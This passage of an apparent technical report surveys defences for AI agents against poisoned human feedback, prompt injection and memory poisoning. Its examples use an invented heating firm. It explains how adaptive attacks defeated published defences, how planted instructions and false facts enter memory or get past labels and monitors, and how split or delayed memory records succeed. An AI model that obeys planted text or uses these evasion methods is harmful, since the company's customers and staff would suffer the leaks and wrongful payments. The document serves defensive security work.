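These numbers count only examples that reach training. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment posted on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a typical training collection, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments in. A company can make attacks harder in a similar way by training on a random sample of the ratings it receives. Suppose Northgate, the invented company, receives 50,000 ratings a year and trains on a random 5,000. An attacker who submits 100 of those ratings would get about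 10 into the training data, rather than the full 100 if the company trained on everything.

### Limits on accounts and prompts

Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so the case for limits on accounts, filters on prompts and delays before release rests only on how their attack works.

The simplest measure is to limit how many ratings from one account can enter each round of training. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 100 ratings must use 20 accounts. The limit helps only if accounts are hard to obtain, so Northgate might count ratings only from customers with a real order. A limit per subject would be stricter and would exclude few honest ratings, since few customers have reason to rate five answers about refunds in a month. Neither limit stops an attacker who persuades many real customers to give the ratings the attacker wants.

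An operator could also discard ratings on prompts that dictate the answer. In the attacks on facts, the prompt contained the false sentence word for word, so software could look for long stretches of text shared by the prompt and the answer. Looking for particular phrases would be less reliable, because several wordings produced similar results. A shared-text filter would also discard some useful ratings, such as those from people who asked the model to correct their spelling. It could miss the attack on code, because that prompt named only one setting and the model wrote the rest of the program.

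### Training that tolerates false ratings

Some researchers have changed how the training method combines many people's ratings, so that a limited number of false ratings does less harm. This is often called robust aggregation.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give less weight to ratings their method is uncertain about. They prove a limit on the total harm, and the part caused by an attacker grows in proportion to the number of reversed ratings. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the method consistently did better with the weights than without them. The proof assumes that rewards follow a simple linear formula, a strong assumption for a language model's answers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes similar protection for DPO, also against a limited number of reversed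 preferences.

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* writes the prompts as well as rating the responses, so the attack differs slightly from reversing ratings. The attacker can choose a subject that no honest user has rated, and a method that looks for disagreement would then find none.

A small set of trusted ratings could provide a comparison for untrusted feedback. *CleanRM* (2026) combines a lot of unreliable feedback with a few ratings known to be clean. In selected examples, models trained this way refused harmful requests that models trained with other reward methods answered. The method was designed to handle mistaken ratings rather than deliberate attacks, and a few trusted ratings may not cover the subject an attacker picks.

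An operator may not need ratings where software can check whether an answer is right. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on rule-checked rewards leaves an outsider no preference labels to corrupt. Northgate could reward its support model for quoting the refund period in the official policy, but it couldn't check in the same way whether a reply was kind or clear. Rules can also have gaps, as Cursor found when Composer began making broken tool calls.

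### Slower releases and narrower tests

A delay between collecting ratings and releasing a retrained model gives staff time to notice, for example, that 40 new accounts all praised the same claim about refunds. An extra week makes little difference to a company that retrains once a month, but it would be a bigger problem for Cursor, whose method depends on fresh data from the current version of its model.

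Tests before release help only if they cover what the attacker changed. Cursor checks each version for regressions, but Jackson and colleagues don't report whether those checks would catch poisoned feedback. General tests probably wouldn't, since they missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and the false facts in *LLM Hypnosis* left general scores almost unchanged. Northgate would do better to ask the old and new models the same few hundred questions about refunds, payments and gas safety, and have someone read every answer that changed. The questions should be open-ended, like those customers ask, and include tasks where the model can take a shortcut.

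The company should run these tests on a model trained on the full data mixture. Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples with almost no effect on their own could create a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind, so testing a suspicious batch of ratings separately could miss an attack.

Even a thorough set of questions will miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger, so it also helps to check what an agent does after release. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that examines each tool call before it runs and, when a call looks dangerous, has a second model check whether the user's request justifies it. The monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. All the malicious calls were the same command in different conversations, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would handle varied attacks.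 A monitor of tool calls would also miss a false refund period in a reply to a customer.

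## Keeping stored text from acting as a command

Text from a forum, a customer record, a log or a saved memory ends up in the same context window. An instruction planted in that text does harm only if the model follows it and the surrounding software carries out the result. Developers can therefore train the model to treat stored text as material to work on, or build the software to limit what the model can do if it follows a planted instruction.

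### Marking text and ranking its sources

The simplest measure is to put tags around stored text and tell the model to treat it as data. Microsoft found that this marking makes injection harder, according to David C. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still acts on it.

Marks work better if the model has learned what they mean. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed training for this. It ranked the developer's system message highest, followed by the user, then web pages and tool results. The model learned to ignore lower-ranked requests that conflicted with higher-ranked instructions and to follow those that fitted the task. OpenAI still uses this vocabulary. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the company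 defines direct prompt injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions.

The ranking depends on where the software puts the text, so it can fail even when the model applies it perfectly. An agent that loads saved memories into the system prompt, as HERMES does, gives a planted memory the highest rank.

### What adaptive attackers did to earlier defences

Many papers on these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that these rates came from weak tests, which used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence. They attacked 12 published defences with methods that adjust to each one. Some of the 12 defend against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content.

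An adaptive attack runs in a loop that generates several texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to write the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the best candidates. In the reinforcement learning version, the scores also update the weights of the model that writes the attacks. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

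| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% for each |
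| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On the benchmark's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as little as 1%, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

In one common trick, attackers presented their task as a step the user's task required. Repeating the user's request does little to stop this, because the injected text appears to serve that request. The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in server logs worked in much the same way. Most of the texts that succeeded against models trained to resist injection were written to look like system messages.

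Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the rates with one another, because each defence had its own set of tests. The attackers also had advantages that a stranger filling in a web form would lack: unlimited computing power and, for the search attack, each detector's confidence score after every attempt. But withholding feedback from attackers is poor protection. The contest participants had limited information about their targets, yet they collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. An attacker can also practise on their own copies of common agent software, as Zang and colleagues did.

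Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. The detector tests on agent memory support a similarly modest view of their value.

### How well current models resist

Developers have since made much more resistant models. The usual test comes from Gray Swan, a security company, and measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July results on this test. Gray Swan launched a public tracker on 1 December, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported some of its scores.

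| Model | Figures published by | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic, July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 64.7% |
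| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 94.3% |

The July and December figures shouldn't be ranked together, because the test may have changed in between. The December gap is still very large. A company that hosts an open-weight model itself, perhaps to keep customer data in-house, may be choosing a model that almost any persistent attacker can steer.

Newer Claude models have maintained the July standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick and repetitive work, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden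 commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's test, mostly when it had to operate a graphical screen. Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic runs in its products.

The same model can score very differently depending on what the tester counts. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, updated in August, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 3.77%, compared with 20% in the table. OpenAI measured the share of attempts that succeeded, while Gray Swan measured whether any of 15 attempts succeeded. The two also used different attacks. TechRepublic says OpenAI's percentages aren't estimates of how likely a real breach is.

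The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts. In February, VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Attempts must therefore have kept failing on some tasks and succeeded early on others, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

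According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, and collects attacks through public contests. That makes its scores harder to inflate than scores on a public list. But attackers are changing their methods. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned in iAfrica's report about long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor (not the detector of the same name in the memory tests), reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider during long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company calls its benchmark the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% figure contradicts that, so the page is better evidence that longer tasks leave models vulnerable than of how vulnerable they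 are.

The harm from a 2% success rate depends on how many attackers there are and what the agent can do. Suppose 100 people each plant 15 messages in the enquiry form at Northgate, the invented heating firm, and each person has a 2% chance of success. About two of them will succeed. The company may never notice if the agent can only draft replies for staff to read, but if it can export the customer list, those attackers will get the list.

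### Labels that follow the data

Security engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, when reliable programs had to work with data from unreliable sources. Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation set out formal rules for it in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Under one of his policies, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that integrity level and can no longer change anything above it. Applied to an agent, this means that anything it computes from untrusted input is also untrusted, and that untrusted values may not decide privileged actions.

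Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, turn this into a check that ordinary software can run. Every message, tool result and argument carries an *integrity label*, either T for trusted or U for untrusted. The symbol ⊔ combines the labels of two pieces of data that went into the same result:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

A consequential tool call, such as paying a refund, goes ahead only if

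label(choice of tool) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) = T

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used, so the software gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the context window. One forum post among 20 official manuals is enough to make the output untrusted. Labels depend on where the text came from, so the software doesn't need to recognise an attack, and an attacker can't change a label with clever wording.

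A second label protects secrets by listing who may read each item. When the agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read a customer's record and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the price agreement, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla. This rule limits what the agent can leak, but on its own it doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent.

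The design by Costa and colleagues normally checks its rules just before each tool call and treats the agent's reply to its own user as harmless. That default would have missed the image link in the ForcedLeak attack. The design can also check replies, and any agent whose replies can display external images or links needs that check.

Applied strictly, the integrity rule makes an agent safe but close to useless. As soon as the sales agent reads a stranger's enquiry, its whole context becomes untrusted, and it can't send a message for the rest of the session. David C recommends a rule of thumb that is almost the same: a model that reads someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. The rule of thumb came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company could follow it without new software by giving the agent that reads enquiries only tools it would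 let a stranger use. For the agent to do more, its designers have to let it use the enquiry without letting the text influence which actions it chooses.

### One enquiry through CaMeL

In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern as a way of doing this. One model plans and can call tools but never receives untrusted text. A second, *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES as implementations of the pattern.

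*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which fixes the plan from the user's request before either of its models reads anything untrusted. Suppose a salesperson at the fictional Northgate asks the agent to summarise lead 4821 and send the summary to a colleague, Sam. The lead contains a real question about a boiler, followed by a planted instruction to email the customer list to an outside address.

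The planning model sees only the salesperson's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program, something like this:

```
lead    = get_lead(4821)
details = ask_quarantined_model(lead.message, fields: product, postcode, summary)
send_message(to: "Sam", text: details.summary)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. It fetches the record and holds the stranger's message as a labelled value, which the planning model never reads. The quarantined model reads the message and fills in the three fields. Before running the last line, the software checks where each value came from.

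| Value | Origin | Label | Use the company permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three steps | The salesperson's request | Trusted | Decide which tools run |
| Lead number 4821 | The salesperson's request | Trusted | Select one record |
| The recipient, Sam | The salesperson's request | Trusted | Receive the message |
| The summary | The stranger's message | Untrusted | Appear as text in a message to a colleague |

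The quarantined model may obey the planted instruction, but it has no tool for reading the customer list or sending email. The program contains no step that exports customers, and nothing in the message can add one. This protection would hold even if the model followed every hidden instruction it read.

The company's rules are harder to write if the salesperson asks the agent to reply to the customer. The address has to come from the lead, so the recipient is untrusted and the strict integrity rule blocks the call. Northgate could make an exception for replies and rely on the confidentiality labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes a rule that lets data leave only if every recipient may read it. Under that rule, the agent could send a reply based on the customer's own enquiry and the public price list, since the customer may read both, but not one that included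 another customer's details.

Other requests don't suit a fixed plan. "Deal with lead 4821" could mean sending a quote, booking an engineer or passing on a complaint, depending on what the customer wrote. Costa and colleagues call such tasks *data dependent*, because no single sequence of tool calls is correct whatever the data contains. Their example is a request to complete today's items on a to-do list.

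### FIDES hides only what it must

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's labels with those of the context so far. It shows the planning model anything that wouldn't downgrade the context's labels and replaces the rest with a named placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the data it stands for. AIOpsShield similarly replaced a visitor's username in logs with "User#12".

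In the fictional Northgate example, the planning model might see that lead 4821 arrived on Tuesday and belongs to the northern region, because Northgate's own system set those fields. A placeholder would replace the stranger's message. The model can then choose its next step with more information than if FIDES hid the whole record.

For data-dependent tasks, FIDES gives the planning model two ways to get information from the contents a placeholder stands for. It can read them directly, which makes the context untrusted and may rule out later actions. Or it can have a quarantined model answer a question about them in a fixed format, which the software enforces as the model writes. If the permitted answers are "quote", "repair" and "complaint", even a completely hijacked model can return only one of those three words.

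FIDES includes the data's format in its label because a yes or no carries less of an attacker's influence than a choice from a list, and far less than free text. A company can then let an untrusted yes or no affect certain actions while preventing untrusted free text from doing so. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) places this approach in the older tradition of access control, in which fixed policies determine which data flows are allowed.

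Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while some of the material they read contains injected instructions. FIDES stopped every attack when suitable policies were on. Without the policy checks, some attacks succeeded against each design tested, including FIDES, so hiding text wasn't enough without rules on tool calls.

With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model. But the basic agent was under the same strict policies, which stop it from acting once it has read anything untrusted. The comparison therefore measures how much usefulness FIDES recovers under the policies, but not how much is lost by having them. With policies off, FIDES's extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3% relative to the basic agent. Both models are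 now old. The stronger one, o1, gained more from the design, so current models may handle it better still, though that is a guess from two data points.

FIDES controls where data goes, but an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something. If the agent books an engineer only for customers with a service contract, a booking reveals that the customer has one. Costa and colleagues accept such indirect leaks because blocking them would mean blocking most useful calls. They also assume that the user's message and the system prompt are trustworthy, so FIDES would label as trusted a pre-filled "summarise with AI" request or a poisoned memory that the software copies into the system prompt.

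### Whether trained resistance is enough

The main argument for relying on the model is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. The share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% in one generation with Opus 5. In Anthropic's own browser software, with added safeguards, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios, and The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved browser-based injection. A trained model can also do open-ended work that a fixed plan can't, and nobody has to write policies for every tool. An operator who adds monitoring may catch attackers while they are still refining their text. For an agent that summarises documents or drafts replies, a rare failure may be acceptable if a person can correct it.

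David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, by contrast, doubts that models will ever reliably tell data from instructions. In December 2025 he advised designers to plan for the worst case, in which whoever writes the text can use every tool the agent has. Protection should then come mainly from *deterministic* safeguards, meaning rules in ordinary software that give the same result every time. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product promising to stop prompt injection. He is worried partly because databases suffered about a decade of breaches through injected commands before better defaults became common, and companies are now adding language models to most applications.

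The two sides disagree less about technique than about whether a low measured rate of successful injections justifies giving an agent a powerful tool. David C recommends marking untrusted text and logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker early. OpenAI trains its models to resist injection, but it conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

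*The Attacker Moves Second* gives the strongest reason for caution, because defences with attack success rates near 1% failed once someone made a serious effort to break them. The 2026 figures deserve less doubt, since developers now test against adaptive attackers and Gray Swan's attacks come from people competing to succeed. Even so, a test can't prove that no working attack exists, whereas the protection from a rule that stops an untrusted value from setting the payee doesn't depend on how thorough the testing was.

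Someone has to write the rules, they block some legitimate work, and each block makes it tempting to ask an employee to click "approve". Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests tire people into agreeing, and that attackers can talk them into it. It is sensible to match the protection to the action. A model that strongly resists commands in stored text is probably enough for a task whose worst result is a bad draft. For payments, exports and changes to customer records, a fixed rule is worth the lost flexibility, especially when the company runs one of the weaker open-weight models.

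### A false fact with the right label

Neither approach can detect false statements, so a planted one can get past both. The injection benchmarks count hijacked actions, so a 2% score doesn't show how often the model would treat as true a forum post that promises refunds for five years.

In the CaMeL example, the planted instruction couldn't export the customer list, but it could make the quarantined model write that finance had already approved a discount. Sam would then receive a false statement in a message that broke no rule. The design has reduced the planted instruction to a false statement, which is an improvement because it does less damage than a stolen list, but that doesn't help much if Sam believes it. FIDES has the same weakness under the policy Costa and colleagues suggest for messages, which requires a trusted recipient but lets the text depend on untrusted content. Showing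 Sam which sentences came from the customer would at least let him know what to check.

An agent that acts on a wrong parameter can do more harm than one that writes a wrong sentence. Suppose the fictional company Northgate lets an agent pay refunds automatically within 60 days of purchase. The agent fetches the customer's claim, has a quarantined model extract the purchase date, compares it with today's date and pays if the gap is 60 days or less. An attacker who bought a £1,500 boiler last year writes that they bought it three weeks ago. The extracted value is a valid date, it is correctly labelled "untrusted", and the agent follows the plan the company intended. If the policy accepts untrusted dates because a date can't carry an instruction, the agent will pay the attacker's refund.

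Narrower formats don't solve this. The answer to "Is this purchase within the refund period?" takes only one bit, but an attacker who can make it "yes" can obtain a £1,500 refund. Restricting how much information an attacker can send limits their ability to give new orders, but does little to limit how much money a single answer can release.

Designers can still use the label to find the weak point. It marks the purchase date as supplied by the customer, and Northgate's order system has its own record of the sale. If the plan takes the date from that record, the payment depends on a trusted value and the attacker's claim has no effect. Where only the customer knows the answer, as with a new bank account, the system can use the label to send the payment to a person for confirmation. All of this works only if the label is still attached when a later session reads the saved claim.

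## Controlling what is stored: sources, approval and removal

Much of what an agent saves has no official copy. The invented firm Northgate can look up a purchase date in its order system, but for a repair tip, a customer's preference or a colleague's new address, the agent may have only its saved note. An operator can control that note when the agent saves it, while it is stored, when a later session reads it, and after someone discovers that it is false.

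### Rules for what gets in

The simplest control limits what each agent may save. The sales agent at the fictional Northgate needs to record which boiler a lead owns but not refund rules, so the software can reject any entry about refund rules, whoever suggests it. Dash and colleagues recommend narrow rules like this as the first line of defence.

Many memory systems save almost anything. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to agents built on five memory systems and four models. One email claimed that a colleague's address had changed. The planted content entered memory in about 98% of attempts and altered the agent's later behaviour in about 60%.

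Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model judge each entry before the agent saves it. In the middle one of three settings, the judge gives scores from 0 to 1 for the entry's origin (o), reliability (r), type (t) and future use (u). Ordinary software then calculates

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

risk = t × (1 − o)

and saves the entry only if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6.

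An instruction has a type score of 1, and an email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email therefore has a risk score of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the software rejects it. But a fact has a type score of 0, so the formula gives every planted fact a risk score of 0, including a false refund period in the same email. If the judge rates the refund period as essential but unreliable, its usefulness score is 0.6 and the agent saves it. When attackers used polite requests and false facts, this setting still admitted at least 70% of them with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

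The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist, rejects anything that could redirect messages or leak information, and has a second judge look for signs that the text manipulated the first. It admitted about 15% of attacks on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the format. Adding a screen on retrieved memories brought the success rate of the whole attack below 12%, or 20% with Llama. Usefulness fell slightly. On the memory system that Torres and colleagues describe in most detail, a 0-to-1 score for how closely answers matched the correct ones dropped by up to 0.04 with most models. They measured this on a made-up working week. Their attackers didn't know about the defence, and Nasr and colleagues broke 12 other defences by adapting to them, so the 12% figure is probably too low.

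### Entries that do harm only in combination or later

A judge that reads one entry at a time can miss an attack spread over several. The *MemPoison* benchmark has 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the first, a single record contains the whole false claim. In the second, the attacker splits the claim across records. For example, the attacker might mention in separate conversations that a company has two systems for releasing software, that the newer one is faster, and that the newer one is at a particular address, which the attacker controls. In the third, a record, such as a rule to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address, matters only during a particular task.

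The table gives the share of cases in which the agent's later answer matched the attacker's goal, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Single false record | Claim split across records | Record that waits for a task | Correct answers with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94% |
| Ranking retrieved records by source reliability | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% | 94% |
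| Model judges each record before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% | 94% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 94% |

The consistency check stopped nearly all attacks that used a single record, but more than a fifth of the other attacks still succeeded. Ranking by source worked well only against claims split into several pieces, probably because ranking any one piece lower leaves the set incomplete.

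The researchers also traced what happened to records that passed the filters. They removed the planted records from the search results and ran the task again to see whether the answer changed. Across the defences that act before saving, 47% of the records that wait for a task were saved, came back in a search and produced the answer the attacker wanted, compared with 26% of single false records. Many split claims failed only because the search didn't return every piece, and 84% worked when it did. An operator could check retrieved records as a group just before the agent uses them.

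Some delayed attacks look suspicious from the start, though, such as a rule that sends financial reports to an outside address. The model judge stopped slightly more of these rules than of the split claims. The steady 94% in the last column offers limited reassurance, because it comes from separate test cases and doesn't measure how many real memories a filter would discard over months of use.

### Approving exact values

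A person can decide cases that a rule can't, but approving a whole memory is difficult because a summary may contain ten claims. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the person approve one exact value at a time.

PerMIT keeps all outside data in *quarantine*, where the agent can't read or act on an entry until a reviewer releases it. Until then, the agent handles only placeholders, as in FIDES, and a separate model searches the store. When the agent needs a value, a gate shows the reviewer the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. Jiang and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that a value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or a reviewer accepted it for that tool.

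PerMIT's evaluation used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which one tool result plants a memory that takes effect in a later session. With an ordinary searchable memory and no defence, attack success rates ranged from 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 80% on Kimi K2.5. With PerMIT and a language model as reviewer, no attacks succeeded. But even with a gate that accepted everything, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, so the reviewers had few attacks left to stop. Nobody has yet tried to write text that fools them.

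The choice of reviewer affects usefulness more clearly. On a score that combines seven abilities, Kimi K2.5 reached 90 with a perfect reviewer, 89 when it reviewed its own requests, and 50 with a small Qwen model as reviewer, which wrongly rejected useful values. GPT-5.4's score fell from 99 with ordinary memory to 79 when it reviewed its own requests under PerMIT. Kimi's score rose from 54 to 89 with the same change, partly because PerMIT also includes a better memory search.

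An approval in PerMIT covers one value and one tool, with no time limit and no stated purpose. If a salesperson at Northgate, the invented company, approves a customer's email address to send a brochure, the agent may later email something else to that address without asking. Louck's design, described below, uses single-use approvals tied to the tool, the value and the amount. This is safer for payments but interrupts people more often, and Costa and colleagues warned that such interruptions teach people to click "approve".

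PerMIT can also share approvals. Once ten reviewers have accepted an entry, other users' agents can rely on it without asking again. In a test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted entries reached that status. However, each community used one model family for all its reviewing, and Jiang and colleagues' simulations show that the risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes.

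### Labels, versions and expiry dates

Later checks on a stored entry rely on its provenance label. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each memory, how it arrived, that agent's trust score at the time, and every later change. An operator can then isolate everything a compromised agent wrote. This isn't enough for the shared memory at the fictional Northgate, because the support agent creates nearly all the notes. The label also has to identify the customer message or web page each note came from.

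Corrections need the same care, because many memory systems keep an old fact when a new one replaces it and mark the old one as no longer valid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement, then asked ordinary questions. No system enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some never recorded it, and one recorded it but didn't pass the mark to the application. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one higher, though one did so only after a change of settings. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

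The software passed the agents the text of each record without its status, so they had no warning that the policy was out of date. A provenance check wouldn't have helped, because the company itself had written the old policy. When a manager corrects a planted note, agents may likewise keep using the original because they can't see that it has been replaced. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each record as the agent reads it, but it can withhold an old record only if the memory system exposes the record's status or the old and new records visibly conflict.

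An expiry date limits how long an undiscovered false entry can do harm. In the earlier invented example of a false refund post, 50 customer questions gave an 86% chance of at least one wrongful refund. If the post expired after ten questions, the chance would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.94^10), or about 42%. True entries expire too, so someone has to check and renew them. Expiry therefore suits a refund rule, which has an owner who can do this, better than a customer's preference for phone calls.

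### Why a summary loses its labels

A source label is usually stored in a separate field from the text. When the software has a model summarize several entries, it gives the model their text and gets back a summary that doesn't show which words came from which entry. The software then saves the summary as the agent's own note, even if a customer supplied half of it.

Digital signatures don't solve this. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) had an agent summarise an outside supplier's document in one session and use the summary in the next. The summary's signature was valid, but it proved only who had saved the summary. MemLineage also stores *lineage*, the links from each entry to the entries that influenced it, and blocks sensitive actions that trace back to an untrusted entry. With one OpenAI model, the agent sent an email it shouldn't have in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none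 with MemLineage, though the sample is small. The agent could still read the summary under MemLineage, whereas a cruder defence hid old memories altogether.

Suppose the support agent at Northgate, an invented company, reads in the official policy that customers can return a boiler for a refund within 60 days. It also reads a customer's message saying that members of the loyalty scheme have five years. The agent saves both claims in one note: "Boiler refunds within 60 days, or five years for loyalty members." Two members later ask for refunds.

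| How the store labels the information | Refund requested after 30 days | Refund requested after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One note, trusted because the agent wrote it | Agent pays, correctly | Agent pays, wrongly |
| One note, with the label of its least trusted source | Software blocks the payment, although the policy allows it | Software blocks the payment, correctly |
| Two notes, each with its own label | Agent pays, correctly | Software blocks the payment, correctly |

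Keeping the sources apart works best here because the summary only put two claims side by side. It wouldn't work for a note such as "this customer bought the boiler 30 days ago and qualifies for a refund" if the date came from the customer, because that conclusion depends on both sources and has to take the lower label. Separate notes also take more space, and an agent that reads both may still tell a customer about the five years, since the label blocks only the payment.

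The least-trusted rule also can lower a label but never raise it. *APPA* (2026) proves that its own labels can only move down as an agent takes in more material. Suppose 2% of original notes are untrusted and each summary combines five different notes. A summary is trusted only if all five notes are, which happens 0.98^5 ≈ 90% of the time. A summary of five such summaries draws on 25 original notes and is trusted 60% of the time. After one more round, each summary draws on 125 original notes and only 8% are trusted. By then the label no longer separates suspicious notes from ordinary ones, and staff will want to switch the rule off. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels memory items individually to avoid the same problem within a single session.

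Some of that loss is unnecessary, because a model doesn't use everything it reads. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each tool call and drops the labels of the rest. In tests with Qwen3-8B, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels while missing a real influence in 3.9% of episodes, and a strict policy still blocked all 34 attack calls. Costa and colleagues describe a more cautious method, in which the software finds the messages that mattered and has the model answer again from those alone. The new answer can have a better label because it was generated without the untrusted text.

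Estimates of influence get less reliable over a long chain of summaries. MemLineage ignores links weaker than a chosen cut-off. In a simulation where each summary weakened the measured link, a cut-off of 0.30 was safe for one summary, but it had to be lowered to 0.10 for five. A lower cut-off catches more laundered text but also marks more legitimate notes as untrusted.

### What a stored note may authorise

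*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes software that labels each item by the channel it arrived through. Anything derived from the item inherits its label. The agent can still read an untrusted note, but if the note supplies the payee, recipient or setting for an important action, the software requires support from two independent trusted sources or a user's approval of that exact action. A supplier register and a bank's confirmation would meet the two-source requirement, but copies of a forum post would not, however many there were.

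Across eight models, attacks succeeded 31% of the time without a defence and in none of 4,032 trials with Louck's defence. The agents completed 95.9% of legitimate tasks either way. When Louck removed the second-source route, attacks still failed, but the completion rate fell to 77% because the agents could no longer act on true information from outside.

The zero follows largely from the rule itself, so the usefulness figures are more informative. They depend on how often support exists. In the tests, legitimate actions without support always needed the user's approval. A new customer's bank details appear in no register, so the fictional Northgate would still have to phone. The design also assumes that labels are correct on arrival, and it doesn't stop a false note from influencing an answer.

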